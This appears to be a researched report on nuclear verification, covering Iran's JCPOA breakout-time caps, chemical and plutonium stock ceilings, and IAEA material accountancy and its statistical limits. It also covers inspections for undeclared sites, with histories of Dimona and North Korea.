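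Ten is a planning figure that changes with the assumptions. If Iran took the quick route with 20 per cent tails, it would get about nine significant quantities. Holdren estimates 11 to 14 weapons, assuming that each needs 20 to 25 kg of 93 per cent uranium. He also estimates that Iran could make four or five weapons from the 60 per cent material without enriching it further, though they would be too heavy for a missile.

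### The JCPOA's caps

Before the negotiations, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and about 12,000 kg of enriched uranium, some of it enriched to nearly 20 per cent. The JCPOA, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed and reproduced in full, reduced all three figures together. The last column shows the effects calculated with the formula, assuming each IR-1 centrifuge produces 1 SWU a year.

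| Cap | Limit | Duration | Effect on breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | 5,060 IR-1s enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years | About four and a half months if it were the only cap and Iran used 3.67% feed |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, or the equivalent | 15 years | About three months alone; with the centrifuge cap, about ten and a half |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years | Kept the permitted stock from becoming a short cut |
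| Fordow, the underground plant | No uranium enrichment; 1,044 IR-1s stay, idle or for other isotopes | 15 years | Kept these machines out of the one-year estimate |
| Centrifuge development | Tests with uranium on four advanced types only, with no accumulation of product | 10 years | Nothing at first; slowed the later decline |

The centrifuge and stockpile caps lengthened breakout time much more together than either would have alone. With 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges and plenty of 3.67 per cent uranium, Iran would have needed between five and six weeks to make one significant quantity, which agrees with Heinonen's estimate of four to six. Removing only the enriched uranium would have raised this to about three and a half months, and removing only the centrifuges above 5,060 would have raised it to four and a half. With both removed, Iran would have had to start from natural uranium with 5,060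 centrifuges, which would have taken about 13 months.

Iran could shorten breakout by starting from the 300 kg stockpile it was allowed to keep. That limit counts the mass of the gas, of which about 203 kg is uranium. Enriched to 3.67 per cent, this is far too little for one significant quantity, but using it would save about 960 SWU, or a little over two months of the permitted plant's work. Breakout would then take ten and a half to fourteen months, depending on how well the IR-1s perform. The official figure of one year is within that range.

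The stockpile cap would have been nearly useless without the cap on enrichment level. If Iran's 300 kg of gas had been enriched to 20 per cent, it would have been more than enough for one significant quantity, and the permitted 5,060 centrifuges could have finished the enrichment in about five weeks. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran had already stockpiled about 200 kg of 20 per cent gas before an interim deal in 2013, when analysts put its breakout time at two to three months.

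Defense One compares the variables to sliders. Negotiators can hold breakout time steady by allowing more uranium but fewer centrifuges. This made breakout time useful in negotiations, because it gave both sides a single unit for measuring otherwise unrelated concessions.

This calculation did not include the plutonium limits, because Iran's reactor at Arak was still under construction. Iran agreed to redesign the reactor so that it would produce little plutonium, and none of weapons grade in normal operation. Iran also agreed to send the reactor's used fuel abroad and not to reprocess any fuel for 15 years.

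The American estimate depended on a contestable assumption about stored centrifuges. The JCPOA let Iran keep its surplus machines under IAEA monitoring, including about 1,000 of the second-generation IR-2m. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* reports, citing senior Energy Department officials, that the United States reached twelve months by assuming that Iran would not reinstall these machines during a breakout. Heinonen rates the IR-2m at 5 SWU a year, so a thousand of them could almost match the enrichment capacity of the entire permitted plant. If Iran could have reinstalled them immediately, breakout would have taken about six months. Reinstallation takes time, so breakout would have taken longer than that, but Iran did redeploy the machines fairly quickly after the United States left the agreement in 2018.

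The caps, which took effect in January 2016, also had end dates. Even if everyone had complied, the limit on centrifuge numbers would have lapsed in January 2026, and the stockpile and enrichment limits in 2031. Breakout time would have started to fall as Iran introduced better centrifuges. Heinonen cited estimates that the newest models might be ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1, so 250 to 500 of them could replace all 5,060. Critics complained that the agreement secured a year's warning for only a decade. The complaint was fair, but it doesn't show that a longer agreement was available.

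A state can also exceed a numerical limit by small amounts that nobody wants to end an agreement over. The interim deal required Iran to keep its stock of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 per cent below about 7.5 tonnes and convert the excess to oxide. Heinonen found no IAEA report from the following sixteen months that showed the stock below that level, and he called the pattern "creep-out".

### What a breakout estimate leaves out

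American officials made breakout time their main argument for the agreement. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that Kerry, the secretary of state, was promoting the deal on one seemingly tangible metric, an increase in breakout time from about two months to at least a year. Supporters and opponents in Congress both judged the deal by that number, so its omissions matter.

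Breakout time ends when the state has enough enriched gas. Technicians would still have to convert the gas, make a metal core, assemble the other components around it and fit the result to a missile or other delivery system. Estimates of how long that takes vary widely. Holdren estimates that making weapons would take one month to a year once the material is in hand. The Arms Control Association cites former American officials who put it at about a year. It also cites a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 that Iran could have the material in six months but would need about two years to build the bomb.

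Politicians who treat breakout time as the time to a bomb therefore make the danger look more immediate than it is. The Arms Control Association worries that this could persuade a government that it must attack before the enrichment is complete. But the extra months needed to turn the material into a bomb may be of little use to anyone trying to respond. Once the material leaves a monitored plant, the remaining work can go on in small workshops, where outsiders will find its progress much harder to measure. A government that wants to act while it can still see what is happening has good reason to count only the time until the material is ready.

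The estimate also assumes that a state would break its promise for one bomb. A single untested device makes a poor deterrent, and a state planning to build several would need more material and risk discovery for longer. Breakout time therefore probably overstates the threat in this respect.

Most estimates also assume that the state would use its declared plants, because the numbers of machines there are known. Defense One says that a breakout using only secret sites would take much longer. That was more reassuring in 2015 than it is now, because a secret plant fed with 60 per cent uranium could produce one significant quantity within weeks using a few hundred machines of mixed types, whereas one starting from natural uranium would need thousands of IR-1s to do it in a year. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* warns that enrichment to 60 per cent allows secret sites to be smaller and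 easier to hide.

Even for declared plants, analysts calculate different breakout times from the same inspection reports. They disagree about how fast technicians could reconfigure the machines, how many would break and how much uranium Iran would waste. Advanced centrifuges add uncertainty because they have a shorter public record than the IR-1. In June 2020, when the IAEA was still publishing detailed counts, estimates ranged from three to six months. After the strikes of 2025, analysts lacked the inputs for the calculation. Iran Watch considered several scenarios for secret sites, and its results varied so widely that they are of almost no use to a government deciding what to do. Iran might enrich enough uranium for a small arsenal in less than a month once the sites were running, or might need several years if little of its material and equipment had survived.

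Finally, breakout time measures a state's capability but not its intentions. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about twelve months to between three and six as Iran exceeded one cap after another. Yet Iran told the IAEA about these steps in advance, and the US State Department assessed in 2020 that it was not working on a weapon. The Arms Control Association accepts Iran's explanation that it was seeking sanctions relief. The shorter time still mattered because it would have left less warning if Iran had later decided to build a weapon.

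Levite and Dalton agree that a focus on material alone can produce "very misleading assessments", and say that the estimate depends heavily on the scenario. But they explain that analysts keep returning to material because it is the bottleneck outsiders can most easily count. That seems a good enough reason to write limits in terms of material, but it doesn't justify treating the resulting number of months as a forecast.

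### Ceilings on chemicals and plutonium

Governments have set other quantity limits without calculating a breakout time. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets members keep some Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, which have few or no uses outside weapons. A member may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in any year.

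The convention restricts equipment as well as stocks, much as the JCPOA did. Apart from some smaller allowances, a member may produce these chemicals only at a single small-scale facility that its government has approved. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The operator may not set up the production lines to run continuously.

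One tonne of nerve agent is still dangerous. The Aum Shinrikyo sect attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a few kilograms of impure sarin. The ceiling makes more sense as a limit on military stockpiles, because it keeps a member's permitted stock far below the tens of thousands of tonnes that the United States and the Soviet Union once held for war. Purpose still matters below the ceiling, since a member that holds 50 kg without a permitted purpose breaks the convention.

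Japan's ceiling on plutonium is a national policy. In July 2018 its Atomic Energy Commission decided that the country would reduce its stock of separated plutonium and not let it exceed the level at the time, about 47 tonnes, or roughly 5,900 significant quantities of 8 kg each. Japan's breakout time, measured as the time to acquire material for one bomb, is effectively zero because the plutonium is already separated. The ceiling is meant to show that Japan separates plutonium only to use it as reactor fuel.

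Japan has stayed below the ceiling so far. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum reports that at the end of 2025 it held about 9.9 tonnes of plutonium at home and 34.5 tonnes abroad, of which 21.7 were in the United Kingdom and 12.8 in France. The ceiling applies to the total, which was about 44.4 tonnes, the same as a year earlier. But the amount in Japan grew by about 1.3 tonnes, or some 160 significant quantities, from the 8.6 tonnes that the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025) gives for the end of 2024. A shipment of reactor fuel from France in November 2025 probably accounts for the increase.

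*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) emphasises that all nuclear material in Japan is under IAEA safeguards. The agency would therefore have a chance of noticing if any went missing. Japan has not yet had to limit a large domestic plant's output to stay under the ceiling. In 2024 and 2025, it recovered no new plutonium and loaded no new plutonium fuel into its reactors. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects workers to complete the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in the current fiscal year but not to recover any plutonium there that year. It also expects the Takahama power station to use about 0.7 tonnes of plutonium in mixed plutonium and uranium fuel. Japan can add about three tonnes to its stockpile before reaching the ceiling. After that, Rokkasho can separate plutonium only as fast as Japan's reactors consume it.

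## Counting the material and equipment a state declares

Japan's plutonium ceiling and the JCPOA's uranium caps both depend on someone checking how much material a state has. The IAEA does this under safeguards agreements in NPT member states without nuclear weapons. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the objective from the standard text of these agreements as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities. Diversion includes removal for unknown purposes, so inspectors don't have to prove that missing material went into a weapon.

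### From declaration to conclusion

A plant's operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the government passes these on to the IAEA. The government also provides design information, which covers the plant's layout, how material moves through it and where the operator will measure the material. Under the original rule, a state could wait to provide the design information until six months before nuclear material entered a new plant. The present rule, Modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the state decides to build. Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* points out that earlier notice lets the agency design better safeguards for the plant.

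Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings. They divide it into "material balance areas", choose where to measure what enters and leaves each one, and list the equipment the plant cannot run without.

Inspectors next check the opening inventory. A reactor holds its material in separate items, mostly fuel assemblies, so inspectors can count them and test whether any are dummies. Enrichment and reprocessing plants handle gas, liquid and powder, so inspectors weigh the containers and detect gamma rays or neutrons through the container walls. They also send small samples to a laboratory, which gives a more accurate result but normally destroys the sample. They group similar containers and measure a selection from each group.

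Inspectors need their own measurements because an operator could falsify its records so that they balance. If 10 kg of plutonium were missing, for instance, the operator could record an extra 10 kg as waste.

Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. Comprehensive safeguards agreements explicitly provide for both, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*. A power reactor may run for 18 months without refuelling, and nobody can count the fuel inside during that time. If the seal on the core is intact, inspectors can carry forward their last count. This unbroken record is called continuity of knowledge.

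About once a year the operator takes a complete physical inventory. Inspectors verify it, compare it with the books and look into any difference. The IAEA then reports its findings to the state and draws a conclusion for the year.

### How quickly inspectors should notice a loss

The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table lists the agency's estimates of this time alongside the detection goals given in Lyman (2005), *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

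| Material | One significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide and other compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

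For the most dangerous materials, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that took plutonium oxide the day after an inspection could have finished metal parts before the next monthly check. The conversion estimates assume that the state has already built its conversion plant and tested the rest of the bomb, and they leave out transport and final assembly, so many states would take longer. The agency can relax the goals for a country with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, once it has concluded that the country has no undeclared material.

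### Why the books never balance exactly

At the end of each period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include anything the plant produced, and shipments include measured waste. Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 560 kg at the end. Its MUF is 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

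A fuel store with numbered assemblies should have a MUF of zero, and any other result means something has gone wrong. In a plant that handles liquid or powder, all four figures come from measurements with small errors, which rarely cancel out, so the MUF is rarely zero. It can be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. Exact zeros every year would suggest that someone was adjusting the figures.

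Some material also stays in the equipment, where it is hard to measure. Soon after a plutonium fuel plant opened at Tokai in Japan in 1988, powder began sticking to the inside of its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator's detectors could measure the powder in place only to within about 15 per cent, so even if all 69 kg was in the gloveboxes, the measurement could not rule out the loss of 8 kg.

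The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group, made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. Lyman gives no evidence that anyone had taken plutonium. But the agency aimed to detect a loss within a month, and this discrepancy took more than two years to settle even after it became public.

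Tokai's reprocessing plant had a different problem. Its records started with estimates of the plutonium in the used fuel it received from reactors. By January 2003, those estimates were a total of 206 kg higher than what the plant had measured. Japan later attributed 147 kg of this to waste, fuel cladding and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the quantities in waste and cladding so precisely.

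### A plant that separates eight tonnes a year

Measurement error matters more as a plant gets bigger. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent when an operator closes a material balance. In a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that means a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors have to decide how large a MUF should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in one honest year out of twenty, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But a state that took exactly 132 kg would escape half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the true loss has to be another 132 kg higher:

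3.29 × 1% × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same formula in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. Lyman reports that Miller got 246 kg for the Rokkasho plant, which Japan was then planning, assuming one inventory a year.

Detection becomes likely when a state takes 263 kg. If it took 80 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 26 per cent. If it took 8 kg, enough for one bomb by the agency's planning figure, the chance would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if it had taken nothing. At this scale, an annual balance therefore provides almost no information about whether one bomb's worth of material is missing.

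The IAEA once used the formula to set a realistic target for each plant. It later dropped the target, and Lyman suspects that dropping it helped to conceal how poor the method's results were. He also takes the unchanged 1 per cent figure as a sign that measurement had barely improved since Miller wrote. That is weak evidence, because the agency set the figure in the 1970s as a level plants could achieve in normal operation, and modern instruments may do better. But halving the uncertainty would only reduce the 263 kg to 132 kg. Reliably detecting an 8 kg loss would require an uncertainty of about 0.03 per cent.

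### Frequent balances, cameras and process monitoring

Taking inventory more often would make smaller losses detectable. In one week the same plant would separate only about 154 kg, so an uncertainty of 1 per cent would be 1.5 kg and the detectable loss about 5 kg. Miller calculated that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity. But cleaning out a large plant and measuring everything in it takes about a week, so a plant that did this weekly would hardly ever run. Operators instead use near-real-time accountancy, which estimates how much material is inside the equipment while it is working, though these estimates also have errors.

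Frequent balances are also less helpful against slow theft. A state could take 8 kg over a year by removing about 150 g a week, far below what any weekly balance would detect. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, and if the errors were independent, the annual uncertainty would fall to about 11 kg. But a badly calibrated tank gives the same error every week, and if all the errors were like that, the total uncertainty would be 80 kg again.

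An accident at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain tested near-real-time accountancy, which the operator and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had described in 2001 as fully operational there. A pipe feeding one of the tanks in which the plant measured incoming material later leaked for months, leaving about 190 kg of plutonium on the floor of a sealed cell. The accounting staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and took another month to confirm the cause. Accountancy revealed the leak before any safety instrument gave a warning, but far too late to meet a one-month goal. The operator later said that its accounting system was not designed to track material closer to real time.

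Two other measures, surveillance and process monitoring, rely less on accounting records. Surveillance makes plutonium harder to remove, because a thief has to get it through thick shielding and past cameras and radiation detectors. Process monitoring tracks the level and density of liquid in the tanks, so inspectors can ask why a tank has emptied when no transfer was due. These measures probably make diversion from a large plant much riskier than Miller's figure alone suggests. But they do not produce a comparable number, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much protection they add.

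Lyman called the safeguards planned for Rokkasho the state of the art, but he was not convinced by them. In the reports he had seen, no one claimed that the safeguards could meet the IAEA's detection goals. The agency would share an on-site laboratory with the operator, which created an opportunity for tampering. The system's designers also credited their success mainly to open cooperation among the agency, Japan and the operator, which a state planning to divert plutonium would be unlikely to offer.

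NPPP (2014), a nonproliferation project at the University of Texas, found that people had discussed better safeguards for decades without adopting them. It blamed cost, concerns about sovereignty, and industry's dislike of intrusive inspections.

Rokkasho has still not begun commercial operation. Construction started in 1993. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) gives the original completion date as 1997. The 27th and most recent postponement followed problems with the review of the plant's earthquake design, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The current deadline is the end of March 2027. The local governor expects the plant to miss that date too, though the national government still supported it in May 2026, according to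 Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026).

*New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) summarises the operator's plan of January 2026, under which output rises slowly. The table applies Miller's formula to that plan and to the plant's full design capacity, assuming one balance a year and an uncertainty of 1 per cent.

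| Stage | Plutonium separated | Loss that the books alone would reliably reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of fiscal year 2027 | 0.6 tonnes | 20 kg, or 2.5 significant quantities |
| Fiscal year 2030 | 3.2 tonnes a year | 105 kg, or 13 |
| Full design capacity | 6.6 tonnes a year | 217 kg, or 27 |

### Monitoring enrichment and centrifuges in Iran

Material accountancy worked much better at Iran's enrichment plant under the JCPOA. With 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, Natanz could process natural uranium containing about 63 kg of uranium-235 a year. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2 per cent at enrichment plants, so the formula gives a detectable loss of less than half a kilogram, compared with a significant quantity of 75 kg.

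Missing uranium was therefore a smaller worry at Natanz than what the centrifuges could do. Operators could rearrange them to enrich uranium further, feed them undeclared uranium, or build more and install them elsewhere. Ordinary safeguards are weak against this last possibility because they focus on nuclear material. The Arms Control Association explains that they do not give inspectors the access needed to account for centrifuges that a state has not installed.

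The JCPOA added monitoring for each of these risks. Iran let the IAEA attach instruments to the pipes at Natanz to measure enrichment continuously. The instruments calculated the enrichment level from the gas pressure and the gamma rays emitted by uranium-235, so inspectors did not have to wait for a laboratory to analyse a sample. Electronic seals recorded whether anyone had opened them and transmitted their status to inspectors on site. For 15 years, inspectors could also request daily access to Natanz.

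For centrifuge production, the agreement focused on two parts that are difficult to make: the rotor tube, which spins, and the bellows, a flexible joint between rotor sections. Iran had to give the IAEA an opening inventory of both, report every change and let inspectors number and count them. It also had to declare the machines that made these parts and accept continuous monitoring of them. Because a numbered rotor is either present or missing, counting parts is much easier than weighing plutonium.

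Inspectors were to monitor rotors and bellows for 20 years, twice as long as the cap on centrifuge numbers was to last. They were also to track Iran's uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment, for 25 years. A secret plant would have needed both centrifuges and uranium, so Iran would have had to obtain each without being caught by a separate set of records.

### Why a gap in the record is hard to repair

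Iran later removed much of this equipment and limited inspectors' access. An inspector who returns after a gap in monitoring can count what is there, but the count does not show how much the state made in the meantime. If a workshop holds 500 rotors after an unmonitored year, it may have made 500, or it may have made 700 and sent 200 elsewhere. Inspectors can compare production logs with purchases of raw material and question the staff, but the state they are checking controls both the logs and the staff.

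War damage makes the problem worse. Suppose inspectors recover 400 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of 60 per cent uranium. The missing 41 kg would be almost one significant quantity, and it could be scattered through the rubble of a bombed tunnel or in a hidden plant. Continuous camera footage might have shown which, but inspectors cannot record it afterwards.

In a report of 27 February 2026, the IAEA assessed that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association expects that building a new baseline will be slow, and recommends counting centrifuges early. It warns that gaps in the uranium and centrifuge inventories are more dangerous together, because Iran could have moved both the uranium and the machines to enrich it. The Association suggests closer surveillance of the remaining centrifuges if some uranium stays unaccounted for. This would make the missing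 uranium harder to use, though it would not fill the gap in the record.

### A correct declaration and a complete one

South Africa shows how much of a country's nuclear history inspectors can reconstruct when its government helps them. It joined the NPT in July 1991, accepted safeguards that September and gave the IAEA an opening list of its nuclear material. Such a list is correct if everything on it exists in the stated amounts, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Inspectors could test whether the list was correct by measuring the material on it, but this could not show whether the list was complete. South Africa had run an enrichment plant outside safeguards for years and might have left some highly enriched uranium off the list.

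To check this, inspectors estimated how much the plant could have produced. They went through its operating records and compared the uranium that had gone in with the product and the tails. Their early calculations did not match the declared figures, and they spent many more months on the records.

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The opening list could still have been complete, because it had to cover the material South Africa possessed in 1991, not its past use. The IAEA eventually concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

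A finding of "consistent" is weaker than a finding of "complete". If inspectors estimate a plant's lifetime output at 500 kg of uranium-235 and are wrong by 5 per cent, the error is 25 kg, or one significant quantity. South Africa was also an unusually favourable case, because the plant was closed, the records survived and the government wanted the world to believe it. Inspectors in Iran have had none of these advantages.

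The IAEA makes the same distinction in its yearly conclusions. According to Hiroshima for Peace, in the early 2020s the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful activities. For another 60, it concluded this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. It reached the same limited conclusion for 45 countries that had comprehensive safeguards but no Additional Protocol.

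## Looking for what a state has not declared

An undeclared plant does not appear in a state's accounts, so inspectors cannot find it by checking them. Until 1991 the IAEA concentrated in practice on declared material in declared facilities. That year Iraq, an NPT member under regular inspection, turned out to have a secret weapons programme. Mayhew and colleagues recount that this discovery led governments to give the agency more information and wider access. Inspectors can now use methods ranging from satellite photographs to searches of suspected buildings, but a state can more easily obstruct the methods that require more of its cooperation.

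### Images, trade records and dust

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission. Their images show a reactor fairly well, because it is large and has to get rid of heat. A centrifuge plant is much harder to recognise, since it can fit inside an ordinary industrial hall or a tunnel. Images are most useful once analysts have a reason to look at a particular place, and they can also show that someone has since demolished a building there.

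The first reason to look for an undeclared site often comes from people. The enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, when an Iranian exile group named several nuclear sites at a press conference. According to the Congressional Research Service, former American officials said the US government had already known about at least some of the work. IAEA inspectors reached the sites the following February.

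Trade records can reveal a secret plant before it opens. Centrifuges need strong, light materials, special bearings and precise electrical equipment, and many countries have to import some of these. Governments with an Additional Protocol report exports of specially designed nuclear equipment within 60 days of the end of each quarter, as NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020) explains. The IAEA can compare those reports with what the buyer has declared. But the reports leave out smuggled goods, and many useful parts also have other industrial uses. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private firms for years before governments broke it up.

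If inspectors can get inside a building, they can test its dust. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory searches the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium. A uranium oxide particle one thousandth of a millimetre across contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough for the laboratory to measure what share of them are uranium-235. Such particles lodge in cracks and ducts and often survive cleaning.

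Inspectors can tell from a particle what kind of material was present, but not how much there was or why. At Fordow, they found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent, above the 60 per cent that Iran said it was producing. Either a brief fluctuation in the centrifuges or a deliberate attempt to make weapons-grade uranium could leave such particles. The IAEA later considered the matter resolved.

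### Rights of entry

The Additional Protocol is a voluntary supplement to a safeguards agreement. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state makes its first expanded declaration within 180 days and updates it by 15 May each year. The declaration covers equipment manufacture, research and the state's plans for its nuclear industry over the next ten years.

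The protocol also gives inspectors access to more places. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the IAEA may request this access either to check that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity or to resolve a question about a declaration, depending on the place. Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough when they are already visiting a declared site. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any location they specify, including places the state has never declared.

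A state can resist without openly refusing. The IAEA must first give it a chance to answer the question. The state may then ask for "managed access", which lets it cover equipment or restrict inspectors' movements to protect secrets. If it says it cannot admit them to an undeclared location, it must try to satisfy them some other way, such as letting them take samples nearby. The protocol sets no deadline for settling the dispute. A state may also stop applying the protocol. Iran never ratified it, but applied it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

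The standard safeguards agreement gives the IAEA an older power, the special inspection. If the agency decides a state's information is inadequate, it can request access beyond its routine rights. The state has to agree, although the board can declare the matter essential and urgent and require the state to act. The agency has seldom used this power. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992 to clear up questions about plutonium work under its former dictatorship, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

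The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, which the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The state can still use managed access to hide secrets unrelated to the convention.

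No government is known to have demanded a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although members have repeatedly accused one another of breaches. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, and an inspection that found nothing could appear to clear a guilty state. The accused could also retaliate with a demand of its own. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can tell how many.

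### Dimona: visits by appointment

The Americans who inspected Israel's Dimona reactor in the 1960s depended on Israel's cooperation. In January 1963, American intelligence estimated that the reactor, once running at full capacity, could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Before it could use the plutonium in weapons, Israel would need a plant to separate it from the used fuel, and the analysts had no evidence on whether Israel had one. Israeli officials said in 1961 that they planned to build such a plant, in 1962 that they had no such plans, and in 1964 that they had delayed it.

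An American visit to Israel's reactor in September 1962 lasted only 45 minutes. The following spring, President Kennedy asked for two visits a year with access to the whole complex (National Security Archive, 2019). The frequency mattered because fuel has to be removed from a reactor early to yield the best plutonium for weapons. The State Department noted that Israel could unload the fuel every six months, so annual visits might miss a whole batch.

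Officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission did not want to send their regular safeguards inspectors to Israel's reactor, because other governments might suspect those inspectors of spying. They proposed sending other scientists, who would not have the records needed to account for the reactor's fuel and plutonium. Algie Wells, a commission official, warned that such visits would give no assurance that Israel was not using the material for military purposes.

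In July 1963 Kennedy told the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Dimona. Eshkol took more than six weeks to reply. He accepted regular visits in principle but did not commit to two a year, and American teams visited once a year from 1964 to 1969.

The visitors found no weapons work, but Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, told a British newspaper in 1986 that the complex included an underground separation plant. William Burr of the National Security Archive and the historian Avner Cohen write, in an article reproduced by the Italian disarmament school ISODARCO, that the Israelis were skilled at concealment and had reached the nuclear threshold by late 1966. In January 1968, the State Department's official view was still that Israel had not started a weapons programme. When American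 officials pressed Rabin about nuclear weapons in July 1969, he pointed to the visits and said that everything seemed to be working as agreed.

An inspection that finds nothing should be more reassuring if the inspectors were likely to detect any violation. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a site hides weapons work at 50 per cent. If inspectors would miss such work nine times out of ten, a visit that finds nothing should lower the estimate only to about 47 per cent. If they would miss it one time in ten, the estimate should fall to about 9 per cent. Repeating the visit helps little if inspectors are kept out of the same room every year.

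James Spain, a State Department planner, worried in early 1963 that there might be nothing at Dimona and that Israel would build a weapon somewhere else. William Lockling, a diplomat at the US embassy in Tel Aviv, suggested a check that required no access to buildings. He thought Washington could detect a crash weapons programme by watching what a dozen or so of Israel's leading scientists were doing.

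### North Korea: a false declaration and a partial freeze

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, the country reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium in 1990, in a single operation using damaged fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant and sampled its waste.

The laboratories could date the plutonium because one isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium that has already formed, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago someone separated the plutonium. After t years,

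americium-241 atoms / remaining plutonium-241 atoms ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent one year after the plutonium is separated and 16 per cent after three. The samples contained plutonium of different ages, which indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, so there was probably more plutonium somewhere, though the inspectors could not tell how much from the samples. American intelligence later judged that North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs.

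The waste could have helped answer that question. American satellite images showed two sites near the plant that appeared to store waste, and signs that workers had tried to disguise them. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea said they were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. After seeing the images, the IAEA's board backed Blix, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, but did not admit the inspectors to the two sites.

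In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors record where each had been. This largely destroyed another way to check the declaration. Measurements of selected rods could have shown how long the fuel had been in the reactor, and so whether North Korea had replaced an earlier core.

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 set this dispute about the past aside. North Korea froze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and work on two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water power reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA about its first declaration only once a significant portion of the new reactor project was complete, but before key nuclear components arrived, and the project never reached that stage.

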